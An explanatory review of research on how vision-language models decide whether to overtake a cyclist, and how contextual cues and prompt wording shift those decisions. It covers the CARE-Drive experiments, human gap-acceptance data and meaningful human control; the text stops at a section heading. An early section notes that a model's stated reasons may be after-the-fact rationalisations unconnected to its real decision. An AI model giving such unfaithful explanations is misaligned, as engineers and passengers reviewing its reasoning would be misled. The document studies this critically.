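# How contextual cues change the driving decisions of vision-language models

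## Vision-language models as drivers, and what counts as a contextual cue

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. When shown a photograph of the road ahead and asked what the car should do, it names a manoeuvre and usually gives some reasons. A related type, the vision-language-action (VLA) model, also outputs a planned path or control commands for the vehicle. These models learn from very large collections of images and text. This general training makes them attractive for driving, because roads present too many unusual combinations of people, signs and vehicles for anyone to write a rule for each.

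Older designs for automated cars include modular and end-to-end systems. A modular system splits the job into stages (perceive the road, predict what others will do, plan, steer), each of which passes its result to the next. An end-to-end system trains a single neural network to turn sensor data into driving. In *Drive-P2D*, a benchmark of 6,650 questions about road scenes, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that errors spread from stage to stage in modular systems, and that end-to-end networks often reason poorly about cause and effect. They add that VLMs still invent objects and miss important visual details.

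A VLM can act as an adviser, choosing a manoeuvre that conventional software then carries out. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga et al., 2026) used a VLM this way, prompting it to act as an automated vehicle's decision-making component and choose between overtaking a cyclist and staying behind. A VLA model produces the path itself, so no separate planner has to convert "overtake" into distances and steering angles. Either kind of model can also explain a decision to a passenger who wonders why the car is moving slowly or to an engineer reviewing the logs.

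A VLM may give a sensible explanation that cites an oncoming lorry even when the lorry had no influence on its choice. Suryana and colleagues cite earlier research on language models which found that stated reasons can be rationalisations after the fact, and they doubt that training on explanations solves the problem. Alpamayo-R1, a driving model from 2025, learned from explanations that people had written after watching driving videos. A model trained this way might learn how people talk about driving decisions without basing its own decisions on the reasons it gives. One way to check is to remove the lorry and see whether the decision changes.

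### The car behind the cyclist

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have based several studies on one short online video. In it, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta software comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Double solid yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. The Tesla keeps following the cyclist.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed an edited version to 18 specialists in automated vehicles. In the backstory they gave it, the passenger is commuting to an important meeting and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if the car keeps its speed. The cyclist is riding at half that speed, and no safe passing zone is in view. The passenger wants to get past, the cyclist wants a safe distance from the car, and the road policymaker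 who had the lines painted wants everyone to stay in their own lane for safety.

No manoeuvre avoids delaying the passenger, gives the cyclist enough room and obeys the law. If the car stays behind the cyclist, the passenger is late. If it squeezes past within its own lane, it obeys the law but leaves the cyclist too little room. In the 3-metre lane used in *CARE-Drive*, a car 1.8 metres wide leaves only 1.2 metres for the cyclist and the gap between them. If the car moves into the opposite lane, it saves the passenger time and gives the cyclist more room, but it breaks the law. *CARE-Drive* leaves out squeezing past and keeps the other two options.

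Being followed by a car for a long time is also unpleasant for a cyclist, so Suryana and colleagues count the cyclist's comfort as a reason to overtake as well as a reason to keep a distance. Safety considerations conflict too. An empty opposite lane suggests that the car can pass safely, but "no safe passing zone" means that the car cannot see far enough ahead to be sure the lane will stay empty.

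*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) gives rough figures for this trade-off from a simulation of the same situation. A conventional controller, with no VLM, followed the cyclist all the way and reached its goal in 35 seconds. A second version kept running scores for how well the car served the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker. After 11.5 seconds the driver's time-efficiency score fell below a threshold of 0.7, so the software planned a new path, and the car overtook the cyclist and reached the goal in 18 seconds. During the pass, the scores dipped because the car came close to the bicycle, and the policymaker's score dropped because the car had left its lane.

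The threshold of 0.7 in that controller is written in the software, where an engineer can read and question it. A VLM's switch from staying behind to overtaking depends on its training and the wording of the prompt, with no explicit threshold to look up, so researchers have to find the switching point by changing the situation and observing the model's answers.

### Cues, sensitivity and time-to-collision

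A contextual cue is information about the situation, given in the picture or in words, that may be relevant to the decision. Examples include an oncoming car, a vehicle following the automated car, a passenger in a hurry, and the time the car has already spent behind a cyclist.

Whether a cue appears in the image or in text affects how the model's decision can be interpreted. A forward-facing camera can show an oncoming car, but it cannot show a vehicle behind or that the passenger has a meeting at nine. *CARE-Drive* gives the VLM those two facts only in text. A text cue mainly tests how the model uses a fact it has been given. If a cue appears only in the image and the decision doesn't change, the decision alone doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the cue or detected it and gave it no weight.

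Sensitivity here means how much the probability of a decision changes when one cue changes and the rest stay fixed. If a VLM overtakes in 20% of runs when the road behind it is empty and in 50% when a vehicle is there, its sensitivity to that vehicle is 30 percentage points. Sensitivity is neither good nor bad in itself. For many cues it should be zero or close to it. The colour of the oncoming car, for example, should make no difference.

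Time-to-collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until two vehicles would collide if both kept their current speed and path. For two cars heading towards each other in the same lane, it is the distance between them divided by the sum of their speeds. If an automated car travelling at 40 km/h is 100 metres from an oncoming car travelling at 50 km/h, they close at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, so the TTC is 4 seconds.

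Two studies can report the same TTC for quite different gaps if they measure it from different moments. Suryana and colleagues calculate TTC from the passing phase, when the automated car is already in the opposite lane beside the cyclist. Four seconds at that point leaves more room than four seconds measured before the car pulls out, because pulling out takes time.

We can use these terms to distinguish three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the decision changes when the cue changes, whether it changes in the right direction, and whether it changes at the right threshold.

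Suppose a VLM almost never overtakes at a time to collision (TTC) of 1 second and almost always does at 2 seconds. The direction of this change is reasonable, because a longer TTC makes passing safer. But if the car needs another 3 seconds to get back into its own lane, overtaking at 2 seconds would lead to a head-on crash. Researchers can measure the change just by running the model repeatedly, but to judge the threshold they need an external standard, such as the physics of the pass, the behaviour of careful human drivers or expert opinion.

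For some cues, it is open to dispute even whether they should make a driver more or less willing to overtake. A vehicle behind might be a reason to overtake, since a queue is forming, or a reason to hold back, since the car may not be able to drop back behind the cyclist if the pass goes wrong. The right response to a passenger's hurry is even less clear. A medical emergency could justify a manoeuvre that a late meeting does not, but one could also argue that a careful driver learns to resist pressure from a hurried passenger. When a study reports that a model responded "correctly" to urgency, the researchers have already chosen which response counts as correct.

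### What the usual scores miss

Engineers mostly grade automated driving by its outcomes. Collision rate measures how often the vehicle crashes. Trajectory displacement error, or path error, measures how far the planned path lies from a reference path, usually the one a human driver took in a recording. Other scores measure whether the path follows traffic rules. Suryana and colleagues accept that such measures are essential for validating safety, but they argue that in many situations several paths are safe, and the scores cannot show whether the system had a good reason for choosing one of them.

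When the opposite lane is empty in the cyclist scene, staying behind and overtaking both end without a crash, so the collision rate is the same for both. Even a model that ignored oncoming traffic would have no collisions if the test scenes contained no oncoming traffic. Under path error, a model that stays behind scores well if the recorded driver also stayed behind, whether the model weighed the gap, obeyed the yellow lines or simply never overtakes. One scene with one recorded answer cannot separate these explanations, because such models would behave differently only when something in the scene changes.

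Many VLM benchmarks measure how accurate a model's decisions are, which is useful, but not how sensitive those decisions are to contextual cues. For its main decision task, for example, *Drive-P2D* shows the model a road image, asks for the best action and compares the choice with an answer that two experienced drivers have labelled.

For one part of the benchmark, Tang and colleagues picked out 60 pairs of near-identical scenes and checked how often a model got both scenes in a pair right. They compared this rate with the square of the model's accuracy on single images, which is the rate expected if its successes are independent. A model that is right 60% of the time, for example, should get both right about 36% of the time. Almost every model scored below its expected rate. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on features the two pictures share. That is plausible,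 because a model that gives both pictures the same answer must get one wrong whenever the right answers differ. But two similar pictures can differ in several small ways at once, so the test can show that a model confuses similar scenes without showing which detail it failed to use.

### Why a decision should follow reasons

Much of this work draws on meaningful human control, an idea from philosophy that grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons. The first proposal in that debate was usually to keep a person "in the loop". *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains that this guarantees little when the machine works far faster, and at a far larger scale, than a person can supervise.

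In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it. Tracking, the condition that matters for contextual cues, requires that the system demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances.

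The tracking condition draws on two older theories. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action only if their way of deciding would have responded to strong reasons for acting otherwise. Robert Nozick holds that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Like both theories, the tracking condition depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, so a single good decision does little to show that it is met.

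Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to sort photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies perfectly. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not, and the program was sorting by snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a VLM that stays behind every cyclist in heavy traffic may be responding to the traffic, but it may equally be responding to the yellow lines or the word "cyclist".

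Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the condition to cars. A vehicle's behaviour should vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people, who include designers, policymakers and society at large as well as the driver. The paper ranks these reasons by how close they are to the vehicle's behaviour. The driver's immediate intention to brake or steer is closest, plans such as getting home are further away, and laws and social norms are furthest.

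Their example is the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which the car's sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time, so he was in control of it in the everyday sense. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car could not respond to that intention when he failed to act on it himself. In the cyclist scene, the passenger's wish to reach the meeting is a plan and the double line is a norm, and the car cannot follow both.

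Tracking does not supply the list of relevant reasons, as Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven acknowledge. They allow that people may agree on the condition and still disagree on whether a given system meets it, that a system can be under meaningful human control and serve bad ends, and that somebody has to decide how much responsiveness is enough for a given purpose. They say an automated driving system should always comply with all traffic rules, and sometimes with some unwritten conventions.

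Taken literally, that means the car should stay behind the cyclist. *CARE-Drive*, which is presented as a test of the same condition, uses overtaking as its reference answer because most of the experts recommended it. The two works share a philosophy but reach opposite answers because they rank the law differently.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, adds that the reasons a system tracks must be normative, meaning considerations that really do count in favour of an action. A version of the condition that tracks the wrong kind of reason is morally problematic. By that standard, a test must show that a VLM reacts to a passenger in a hurry, and somebody must also argue that the hurry is a reason to cross the line. Experiments can answer the first of the three questions by themselves, but the other two need an argument about what the car ought to do.

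### Odds, odds ratios and logistic regression

A VLM can give different answers to the same question because it normally generates words partly at random. Researchers therefore run each condition many times and report an overtaking rate, the share of runs in which the model chooses to overtake. When several cues vary at once, they usually use logistic regression to separate the effects.

It uses odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds ratio is the factor by which a cue multiplies the odds of a decision, other cues being equal. In a made-up example, a VLM overtakes in 20 out of 100 runs with nobody behind the car and in 50 out of 100 with a vehicle behind. The odds rise from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 1 (50 to 50), so the odds ratio is 4. An odds ratio above 1 means that the cue makes overtaking more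 likely, one below 1 means less likely, and exactly 1 means no effect.

Logistic regression writes this as an equation for the natural logarithm of the odds, where p is the probability of overtaking:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x stands for a cue, and is, for instance, 1 if there is a vehicle behind and 0 if not. Each β is a coefficient estimated from the runs, and raising e to the power of a cue's β gives the odds ratio for that cue. In the example, β₀ is ln 0.25, about −1.39, and β₁ is ln 4, about 1.39. They add up to zero, which corresponds to odds of 1, or a probability of 50%.

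Odds ratios multiply because their logarithms add. Suppose a hurried passenger halves the odds of overtaking (an odds ratio of 0.5). With both this passenger and the vehicle behind, the odds are 0.25 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the model overtakes in about 33% of runs.

The same odds ratio can mean a large change in behaviour or hardly any, depending on where the model starts. With an odds ratio of 4:

| Overtaking rate without the cue | Overtaking rate with the cue | Change in percentage points |
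|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.9 |
| 20% | 50% | 30 |
| 80% | 94.1% | 14.1 |

Readers need both the odds ratio and the starting rate to work out how often the car would pull out, so an odds ratio is not itself a sensitivity.

A cue's odds ratio also depends on the unit used to measure the cue. A vehicle behind is either present or absent, but TTC varies over a range, and *CARE-Drive* rescales it so that 0 is the shortest value tested and 1 is the longest. The odds ratio for TTC therefore describes the change from the shortest value to the longest. If that range were 8 seconds and the odds ratio were 16, each extra second would multiply the odds by only about 1.4. If the odds ratio for a vehicle behind were 4, the comparison with 16 would not be enough to show that safety affects the model's decisions more than the queue does, because the 16 partly reflects how wide a TTC range the researchers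 chose.

The basic equation also assumes that each cue has the same effect on the log-odds regardless of the other cues, and that each extra second of TTC changes the log-odds by the same amount. A VLM that never overtakes below 5 seconds and always overtakes above it breaks the second assumption, and the fitted curve will turn its sharp threshold into a gradual slope. The fit would be worse for a VLM that overtakes more often as the gap grows to a middling size and less often beyond that, because one coefficient has to average a rise and a fall. Both assumptions can be checked against the raw overtaking rates for each condition, but these are noisy too. With 30 runs and an observed rate of 50%, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 32% and 68%.

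## What human drivers do and what experts recommend behind a cyclist

We could judge a VLM's choices behind a cyclist against what human drivers do or what specialists in automated vehicles recommend. The evidence from drivers is strongest on how they respond to oncoming traffic. For the effects of being in a hurry or having a vehicle behind, we rely much more on interviews with specialists.

### Judging the gap to an oncoming car

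A driver who wants to overtake on a two-way road has to decide whether the gap to the next oncoming vehicle is large enough. Traffic researchers call this decision gap acceptance. The driver accepts the gap by overtaking or rejects it by waiting.

*In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) studied 30 people in a driving simulator. Each participant drove along a straight rural road behind a car that slowed to 45 km/h and blocked the view ahead. When the participant moved out to look, an oncoming vehicle appeared 240 or 280 metres away, with a time-to-arrival of 6 or 10 seconds. Time-to-arrival is how long the two vehicles take to reach each other at their current speeds, so for head-on traffic it is calculated the same way as TTC.

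Across 3,438 decisions, drivers overtook more often when the oncoming vehicle was further away, when it would take longer to arrive, and when they were driving faster. In the logistic regression, the extra 40 metres multiplied the odds of overtaking by roughly 7, and the extra 4 seconds by roughly 3.

Drivers overtook more often when the approaching vehicle was 280 metres away than when it was 240 metres away, even though a faster vehicle at 280 metres can be the same 6 seconds away as a slower one at 240. This suggests that drivers partly judged time by distance. A VLM that receives the TTC as a number in its prompt doesn't have to estimate it, so it can avoid this mistake, but its choices are also harder to compare with those of human drivers.

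Drivers seemed to ignore some cues. On some trials the oncoming vehicle braked for two seconds and then sped up again, and Mohammad and colleagues found no evidence that this changed drivers' decisions. They also found no overall difference between trials in which drivers believed the oncoming vehicle was automated and those in which they believed a person was driving it.

### Drift-diffusion models

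Logistic regression relates the cues to the final choice but doesn't describe how the driver reaches it. Overtaking decisions typically take 1 to 3 seconds, and the gap shrinks during that time. A drift-diffusion model describes this process by assuming that the driver gathers evidence from moment to moment, with some error, until there is enough to decide.

Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2023), in *Modeling Gap Acceptance in Overtaking*, write the accumulation as:

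dx/dt = s(t) + ε(t)

Here x is the balance of evidence, with positive values favouring overtaking and negative values favouring staying behind. The drift, s(t), is the push that the current gap gives to x, and ε(t) is random noise. The driver overtakes when x reaches an upper threshold and stays behind when it reaches a lower one. The drift depends on the time-to-arrival (TTA) and the distance d:

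s(t) = α(TTA(t) + βd(t) − θ)

The number β sets how much each metre counts relative to each second, θ is the critical size of the combined gap, and α sets how strongly the gap pushes the evidence. If the combined gap is larger than θ, the evidence drifts towards overtaking. With made-up values of α = 1, β = 0.05 and θ = 20, the four gaps in the 2024 experiment would start with these drifts:

| Distance | Time-to-arrival | Speed of oncoming car, if the driver is doing 45 km/h | Initial drift |
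|---|---|---|---|
| 240 m | 6 s | 99 km/h | −2 (towards staying) |
| 280 m | 6 s | 123 km/h | 0 (no push either way) |
| 240 m | 10 s | 41 km/h | +2 (towards overtaking) |
| 280 m | 10 s | 56 km/h | +4 (more strongly towards overtaking) |

The noise explains why the same driver can accept a gap on one trial and reject an identical gap on the next. It matters most when the drift is close to zero.

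The model also has to explain why people who are already driving fast overtake more. Mohammad and colleagues tested eight versions of it on data from an earlier simulator experiment by Sevenster and colleagues, in which 25 drivers made 2,097 decisions with an oncoming vehicle 160 or 220 metres away. The versions that worked best let the starting value of x depend on the driver's speed, so that a fast driver begins closer to the overtaking threshold. In the 2024 experiment, a model with a speed-dependent starting point matched all ten patterns in the data, while one with a fixed starting point matched all but the effect of speed.

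These models describe an average driver, and the people in both experiments were overtaking a slow vehicle, not a bicycle. Passing a car at 45 km/h takes longer than passing a cyclist, so the distances at which they switched don't apply to the cyclist scene, though the direction of the effects probably does. A VLM whose overtaking rate rises with TTC doesn't necessarily decide the way a driver does, because it may receive only one still image and a few numbers and so can't watch the gap change.

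### Passing cyclists on real roads

A driver behind a cyclist can easily slow down and wait if the gap in oncoming traffic seems too short. *Influence of oncoming traffic on drivers' overtaking of cyclists* (Piccinini et al., 2018) varied the time to collision (TTC) with oncoming traffic in a simulator. According to *Understanding and modelling car drivers overtaking cyclists* (Kovaceva, 2019), when the TTC was shorter, more drivers slowed down behind the cyclist, let the oncoming vehicle go by and then accelerated past the cyclist. These drivers also left the cyclist more room than those who overtook without slowing down.

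*Drivers overtaking cyclists in the real-world* (Kovaceva, Nero and colleagues, 2019) found that drivers on real roads passed closer to the cyclist when a vehicle was coming the other way. It used recordings from UDrive, a project that collected almost 1.8 million kilometres of everyday driving from 120 cars fitted with cameras and sensors in six European countries. *Drivers’ and cyclists’ safety perceptions in overtaking maneuvers* reports that drivers feel less safe when an oncoming vehicle has a low TTC, whereas cyclists feel less safe when the car passes close to them or at high speed. A test that varies only the TTC therefore addresses drivers' main concern but not cyclists'.

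*CARE-Drive* cites the UDrive study for a human benchmark: drivers complete the manoeuvre with an oncoming vehicle present at a mean TTC of 3.30 seconds (standard deviation 1.70). That figure probably belongs to a moment before completion. Kovaceva's team measured TTC when the driver began to steer out, when passing began and when passing ended, and she reports an average of only 1.8 seconds for the end of passing.

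A rough calculation points to the start of passing, which the study defines as the moment when the front of the car is three metres behind the bicycle. Passing ends when the rear of the car is three metres ahead of it. To pass, the car has to gain about 12 metres on the cyclist, including the lengths of both vehicles. If it is going 30 km/h faster, that takes about 1.5 seconds, which would reduce a TTC of 3.3 seconds to 1.8.

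Suryana and colleagues use a TTC of 8.5 seconds in one of their test scenes and call it conservative. It is well above both averages, so they are right whichever moment the 3.30 seconds refers to. But neither average is a threshold for overtaking. The UDrive team extracted completed overtakes, so the averages cover only gaps that drivers accepted. Finding the threshold also requires data on the gaps drivers rejected, which researchers need experiments like the one by Mohammad and colleagues to collect.

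### Delay, hurry and a vehicle behind

*CARE-Drive* relies on three earlier studies for the effects of waiting. It cites Kinnear and colleagues (2015) for the finding that long delays behind slow road users frustrate drivers and make them more inclined to consider overtaking, and Llorca and colleagues (2013) for changes in overtaking behaviour as the delay grows over tens of seconds. It also cites Oskina and colleagues (2023), who found that cyclists feel less comfortable and more at risk when a vehicle follows them closely for a long time.

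Based on this research, Suryana and colleagues assume that the cyclist becomes uncomfortable after 10 seconds and the driver becomes impatient after 15 seconds. They set the time behind the cyclist at 24 seconds to exceed both thresholds. These thresholds are less certain than they seem, because *CARE-Drive* elsewhere cites the same study by Oskina and colleagues for discomfort after about 20 seconds.

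It's also unclear whether 24 seconds of waiting is a good reason to overtake. In the scene from the Delft interviews, the cyclist rides at half the car's speed, so 24 seconds behind the bicycle delays the passenger by 12 seconds on a 20-minute journey. A driver who crosses a double line at that point does so out of irritation or because the wait could last much longer. If a VLM becomes more willing to overtake after 24 seconds, its behavior changes in the same direction as that of human drivers, but that doesn't justify the change.

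Three of the interviewed experts also expected the person in the car to take the wheel and overtake to avoid being late. One of them said that drivers know the rules but weigh the risk of breaking them against the need to stay on schedule. Another expert said that the car should avoid frustrating the road users behind it. These informed opinions are weaker evidence than the thousands of recorded decisions about oncoming traffic.

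### The expert interviews

Suryana and colleagues contacted 35 specialists and interviewed 18 of them. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry, and all but one were based in the Netherlands, the United States or the United Kingdom. Their fields included motion planning, ethics, traffic psychology and law.

Before showing them the cyclist, the researchers asked what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and which moral aspects mattered. They divided the answers into separate statements, coded them independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. This produced thirteen kinds of reason:

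- risk minimisation and safety
- compliance with traffic rules
- social legitimacy, meaning behaviour that others see as fair and courteous
- fairness and equality
- environmental responsibility
- efficiency of the trip
- comfort
- acceptance by users and the public
- adaptation to local culture and norms
- interaction with other people on the road
- continuous control of the vehicle
- vigilance and readiness of the driver or system
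- handing control back to a human driver

The experts gave these answers before the video, so they weren't choosing reasons to defend a judgment about the cyclist. But the list doesn't show how many of them gave each reason. Five of the thirteen reasons came from one expert each: environmental responsibility, public acceptance, continuous control, vigilance and the handover of control. The last two matter mainly in cars that still rely on a human driver as backup.

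The researchers then showed the experts the edited video and asked what everyone on the road would do next. Those who expected the car to stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Six experts expected an overtake, but five of them described the human driver taking over to do it. The VLM in *CARE-Drive* doesn't have this option.

The researchers didn't ask the experts what the car in the video should do, but some told them anyway. The paper names six who thought the car should overtake. They argued that staying behind could disrupt traffic, make the cyclist uncomfortable, increase emissions or create new risks. Only one expert explicitly said that the car should follow the cyclist, arguing that automated vehicles should keep obeying traffic rules. This was also the only expert with a background in the legal aspects of automated vehicles.

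*CARE-Drive* describes the result as a clear majority for overtaking and uses it to select the prompt for its later tests. The named experts who volunteered a view did favour overtaking by six to one, but those six are only a third of the 18 who took part. One of the six, a human factors specialist, also appears elsewhere in the paper as an advocate of strict rule-following. Later in the interview, Suryana and colleagues asked everyone to rank the possible manoeuvres, including squeezing past, but they left those answers for future work. A count of those rankings would be a much better basis for a reference answer.

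The experts didn't all assume the same law, either. One said that UK drivers may overtake a cyclist in this situation if the cyclist is travelling below 10 mph (about 16 km/h). The cyclist in *CARE-Drive* rides at 13 km/h, so by that account a British driver could overtake legally. The scene is useful as a test because the law conflicts with the other reasons, and that conflict would then disappear.

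Nearly all the experts put safety first, but they didn't always agree on which manoeuvre was safer. One thought staying behind the cyclist avoided a risky move, while another thought it created risk by disturbing traffic. Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the answers. The car must always put safety first. If strict obedience to the law gets in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should do what is practical, as long as it is fully safe. Obeying the law remains the default, and any departure must be justified and tightly limited.

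### Choosing a standard

The average human driver is a poor target for a VLM, because a model that matched people perfectly would also copy their impatience and their misjudgements of distance. In the UDrive recordings, drivers finished passing with an average of 1.8 seconds left before they would have met the oncoming vehicle, and Kovaceva notes that people need at least one second to perceive a danger and react. In the simulator, Mohammad and colleagues discarded 19 trials because vehicles collided.

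The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which develops international vehicle regulations, uses a stricter human benchmark. It assesses automated vehicles against reference models of a "competent and careful" driver in situations such as another car cutting in. Suryana and colleagues object that everyone benefits from avoiding a crash in those situations, so the benchmark helps little when the interests of the passenger, the cyclist and the policymaker conflict. This objection is fair for the scene with an empty road, but when a car is coming the other way, all three benefit from avoiding a head-on collision, and a careful driver is a useful standard.

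Expert opinion has the opposite weakness. It deals with the conflict between interests, but the experts judged a scene with an empty opposite lane. One expert accepted overtaking because the lane was clear, and another expected a driver to overtake only if nobody would be put at risk. These answers imply that oncoming traffic should make the car less willing to overtake, but they don't establish how many seconds of gap are enough. That number has to be calculated from the physics of the pass, with a safety margin added.

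The passenger's hurry is the hardest cue to judge against either human behavior or expert advice. Suryana and colleagues observed that personal motives, such as arriving on time, often shaped what the experts thought *would* happen, while shared interests, such as road safety and the environment, shaped what they thought *should* happen. A VLM that overtakes more readily for a late passenger would therefore act as the experts expect a human driver to, but their advice gives little support for this.

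## Experiments that change the instructions while the road stays the same

Besides describing the road, a prompt for a driving VLM can assign the model a role, tell it what to prioritize, prescribe a way of reasoning and limit the length of its answer. These instructions are not contextual cues, because changing them leaves the road the same. But if the instructions alone can determine whether the car pulls out, any finding about oncoming traffic or a hurried passenger holds only for the prompt used to obtain it. Suryana and colleagues examined the instructions in the first stage of *CARE-Drive*, before examining the traffic.

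### The set-up of CARE-Drive

The scene comes from CARLA, a driving simulator. The model gets one still image from the driver's seat, showing no oncoming traffic, and a text description, in which the car has been following a cyclist for 24 seconds, 10 metres behind, on a road with a 50 km/h limit. Dutch guidance is to stay two seconds behind the vehicle in front, which is 7.3 metres at the cyclist's speed, and the researchers rounded this up to 10.

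Suryana and colleagues place the cyclist 2.5 metres from the centreline of a lane only 3 metres wide. Read literally, that is a metre outside the lane, and the car could pass without touching the yellow lines. They probably meant 2.5 metres from the middle of the road. The models seem to have interpreted it that way too, because every explanation the researchers later checked mentioned that overtaking was illegal.

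Every prompt assigns the model the role of the car's decision-maker. The model answers "case 1" or "case 2", each of which stands for a manoeuvre, and justifies its choice. The researchers considered asking for only the decision but chose not to because they wanted to read the model's reasoning. Decision-only answers would still have been a useful comparison, since the researchers were unsure whether the model's stated reasons drive its decisions.

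Suryana and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, gpt-4.1 and the smaller gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1-nano, and ran each combination of model and prompt 30 times with the same randomness settings. They left out newer models that were already available, such as GPT-5.2, because of cost and limited access.

### Adding the reason list

Some prompts also contained the reason list, thirteen considerations from the expert interviews. Avoiding physical harm always comes first, and the model has to weigh the remaining reasons, including legality, efficiency, comfort and fairness, against each other when they conflict. Some prompts also contained a reasoning template with instructions for thinking the decision through.

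The number of runs, out of 30, in which each model overtook was:

| Prompt | gpt-4.1 | gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Role and reason list | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Role, reason list and step-by-step reasoning | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Role, reason list and branching reasoning | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the reason list, no model overtook. Suryana and colleagues report the same result for prompts with a reasoning template but no list, although their table shows counts only for the plain version. Thirty runs without an overtake are compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, but chance can't explain a jump from 0 to 20 overtakes.

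The list makes the car break the law more often even though safety comes first on it. On an empty road, neither option is obviously going to hurt anyone, so the rule about physical harm doesn't decide between them. The law is then one consideration among many, and the passenger's time and the cyclist's comfort both favour passing.

Suryana and colleagues interpret the zeros as strict obedience to traffic rules. That is reasonable, but a model that never overtakes would produce the same zeros. Replacing the double line with a dashed one, which would make the pass legal, could help tell the two explanations apart.

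The comparison shows that the added text changed the decision, because nothing else in the prompt changed, but not which part of the text was responsible. The researchers always included all thirteen reasons, along with a ranking and permission to weigh the law against other considerations. A single sentence saying that legality is negotiable might have had much the same effect. Suryana and colleagues call the list outcome-neutral because it never recommends overtaking, but it does allow the model to put other considerations ahead of the law. A model could respond to that permission without responding to the cyclist's comfort or the passenger's time.

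*CARE-Drive* is inconsistent about how much the comparison proves. Its abstract describes a way to assess whether human reasons "causally influence" decisions, but its discussion says it makes no causal claim. Both positions are partly right, because the experiment is good evidence that the text of the list changed the model's behaviour but can't show that the model used the items on the list as reasons.

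### Reasoning step by step or in branches

A VLM writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on what it has already written. Text that comes before the decision can therefore change it, and reasoning templates use this effect.

Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step before it decides. Tree-of-thought prompting asks it to explore several lines of reasoning and then choose one. In *CARE-Drive*, the tree has two main branches, staying behind and overtaking, and the model considers the benefits and risks of each.

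Both templates made overtaking more common in all three models. For gpt-4.1, the count rose from 20 to 30 with either template. The smaller models' counts differed slightly between templates, but a gap of three runs in 30 could easily be due to chance. The templates may work by making the model list the advantages of overtaking, which it might otherwise leave out after identifying the double line. The counts are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

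Model size mattered as well. With the reason list alone, gpt-4.1-nano stayed behind the cyclist every time, and even with a template it overtook in about a third of runs. It may have failed to follow a long policy, or followed it but given the law more weight. Suryana and colleagues count its decisions as poorly aligned with the experts. If the experts had favoured staying behind, the same decisions would have made nano the best aligned of the three models.

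### Short answers and long answers

Next, Suryana and colleagues kept gpt-4.1 and the reason list and varied the length of the answer. Some prompts asked for a brief justification of a few sentences, while others set no limit. The short explanations were about a fifth as long on average. The researchers compared the two lengths in three situations: the empty road, the same road with an oncoming car at a TTC of 8.5 seconds, and an empty opposite lane with a vehicle behind. The overtaking rates were:

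| Situation | Step by step, unlimited | Step by step, short | Branching, unlimited | Branching, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 50% | 96.67% | 76.67% | 96.67% |
| Oncoming car | 30% | 0% | 93.33% | 0% |
| Vehicle behind | 16.67% | 10% | 40% | 3.33% |

With branching reasoning and short answers, the model overtook in 29 of 30 runs on the empty road and in none when a car was coming. With no limit on answer length, it overtook in 23 runs on the empty road and in 28 when a car was coming. The difference between 23 and 28 could be chance, but a careful driver would overtake less often when a car was coming, and the runs with no length limit show no sign of that.

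Brevity made the model more likely to overtake on the empty road and less likely when a car was coming, so it did not simply make the model more cautious. In these two scenes, the short answers look more like what a sensible driver would do. They look less sensible in the third scene, where the opposite lane is just as empty but the addition of a vehicle behind coincides with a fall in overtaking from 96.67% to 3.33%.

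In the second stage of *CARE-Drive*, by contrast, short answers have an odds ratio of 0.015, which means that they divide the odds of overtaking by about 67. But that stage used only the scene with the oncoming car. On the empty road, the counts for branching reasoning give odds of 23 to 7 with unlimited answers and 29 to 1 with short ones, so short answers multiply the odds by about 9. A single odds ratio for answer length can't describe an effect that changes direction with the traffic. One of the paper's tables also confusingly labels the short-answer condition "Explanation present", although the model gave an explanation in both conditions.

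It isn't clear why length has such a large effect. A long answer leaves room to argue that 8.5 seconds is enough, while a short one may mention only the most obvious fact in the scene, such as the clear lane or the approaching car. Comparing the explanations from the two conditions could test this idea. If it is right, a developer who shortens the answers to make the car respond faster also changes how it drives.

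The paper also contradicts itself about answer length in the first experiment, the one with the thirteen reasons and the three models. Its method section describes unlimited answers, chosen so as not to constrain the model's reasoning, but its results section describes answers of a few sentences. The results fit short answers much better. In that experiment, gpt-4.1 overtook in 30 of 30 runs with either template. If its true rate were 76.67%, as the later test suggests for unlimited answers with branching reasoning, it would overtake in all 30 runs about once in 2,900 attempts. At 96.67%, the rate for short answers, it would do so about once in three attempts.

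The reason list still has a large effect either way, since gpt-4.1's lowest overtaking rate on the empty road is 50%, far above zero. But the complete switch from never overtaking to always overtaking probably happens only with short answers.

### Choosing a prompt by its outcome

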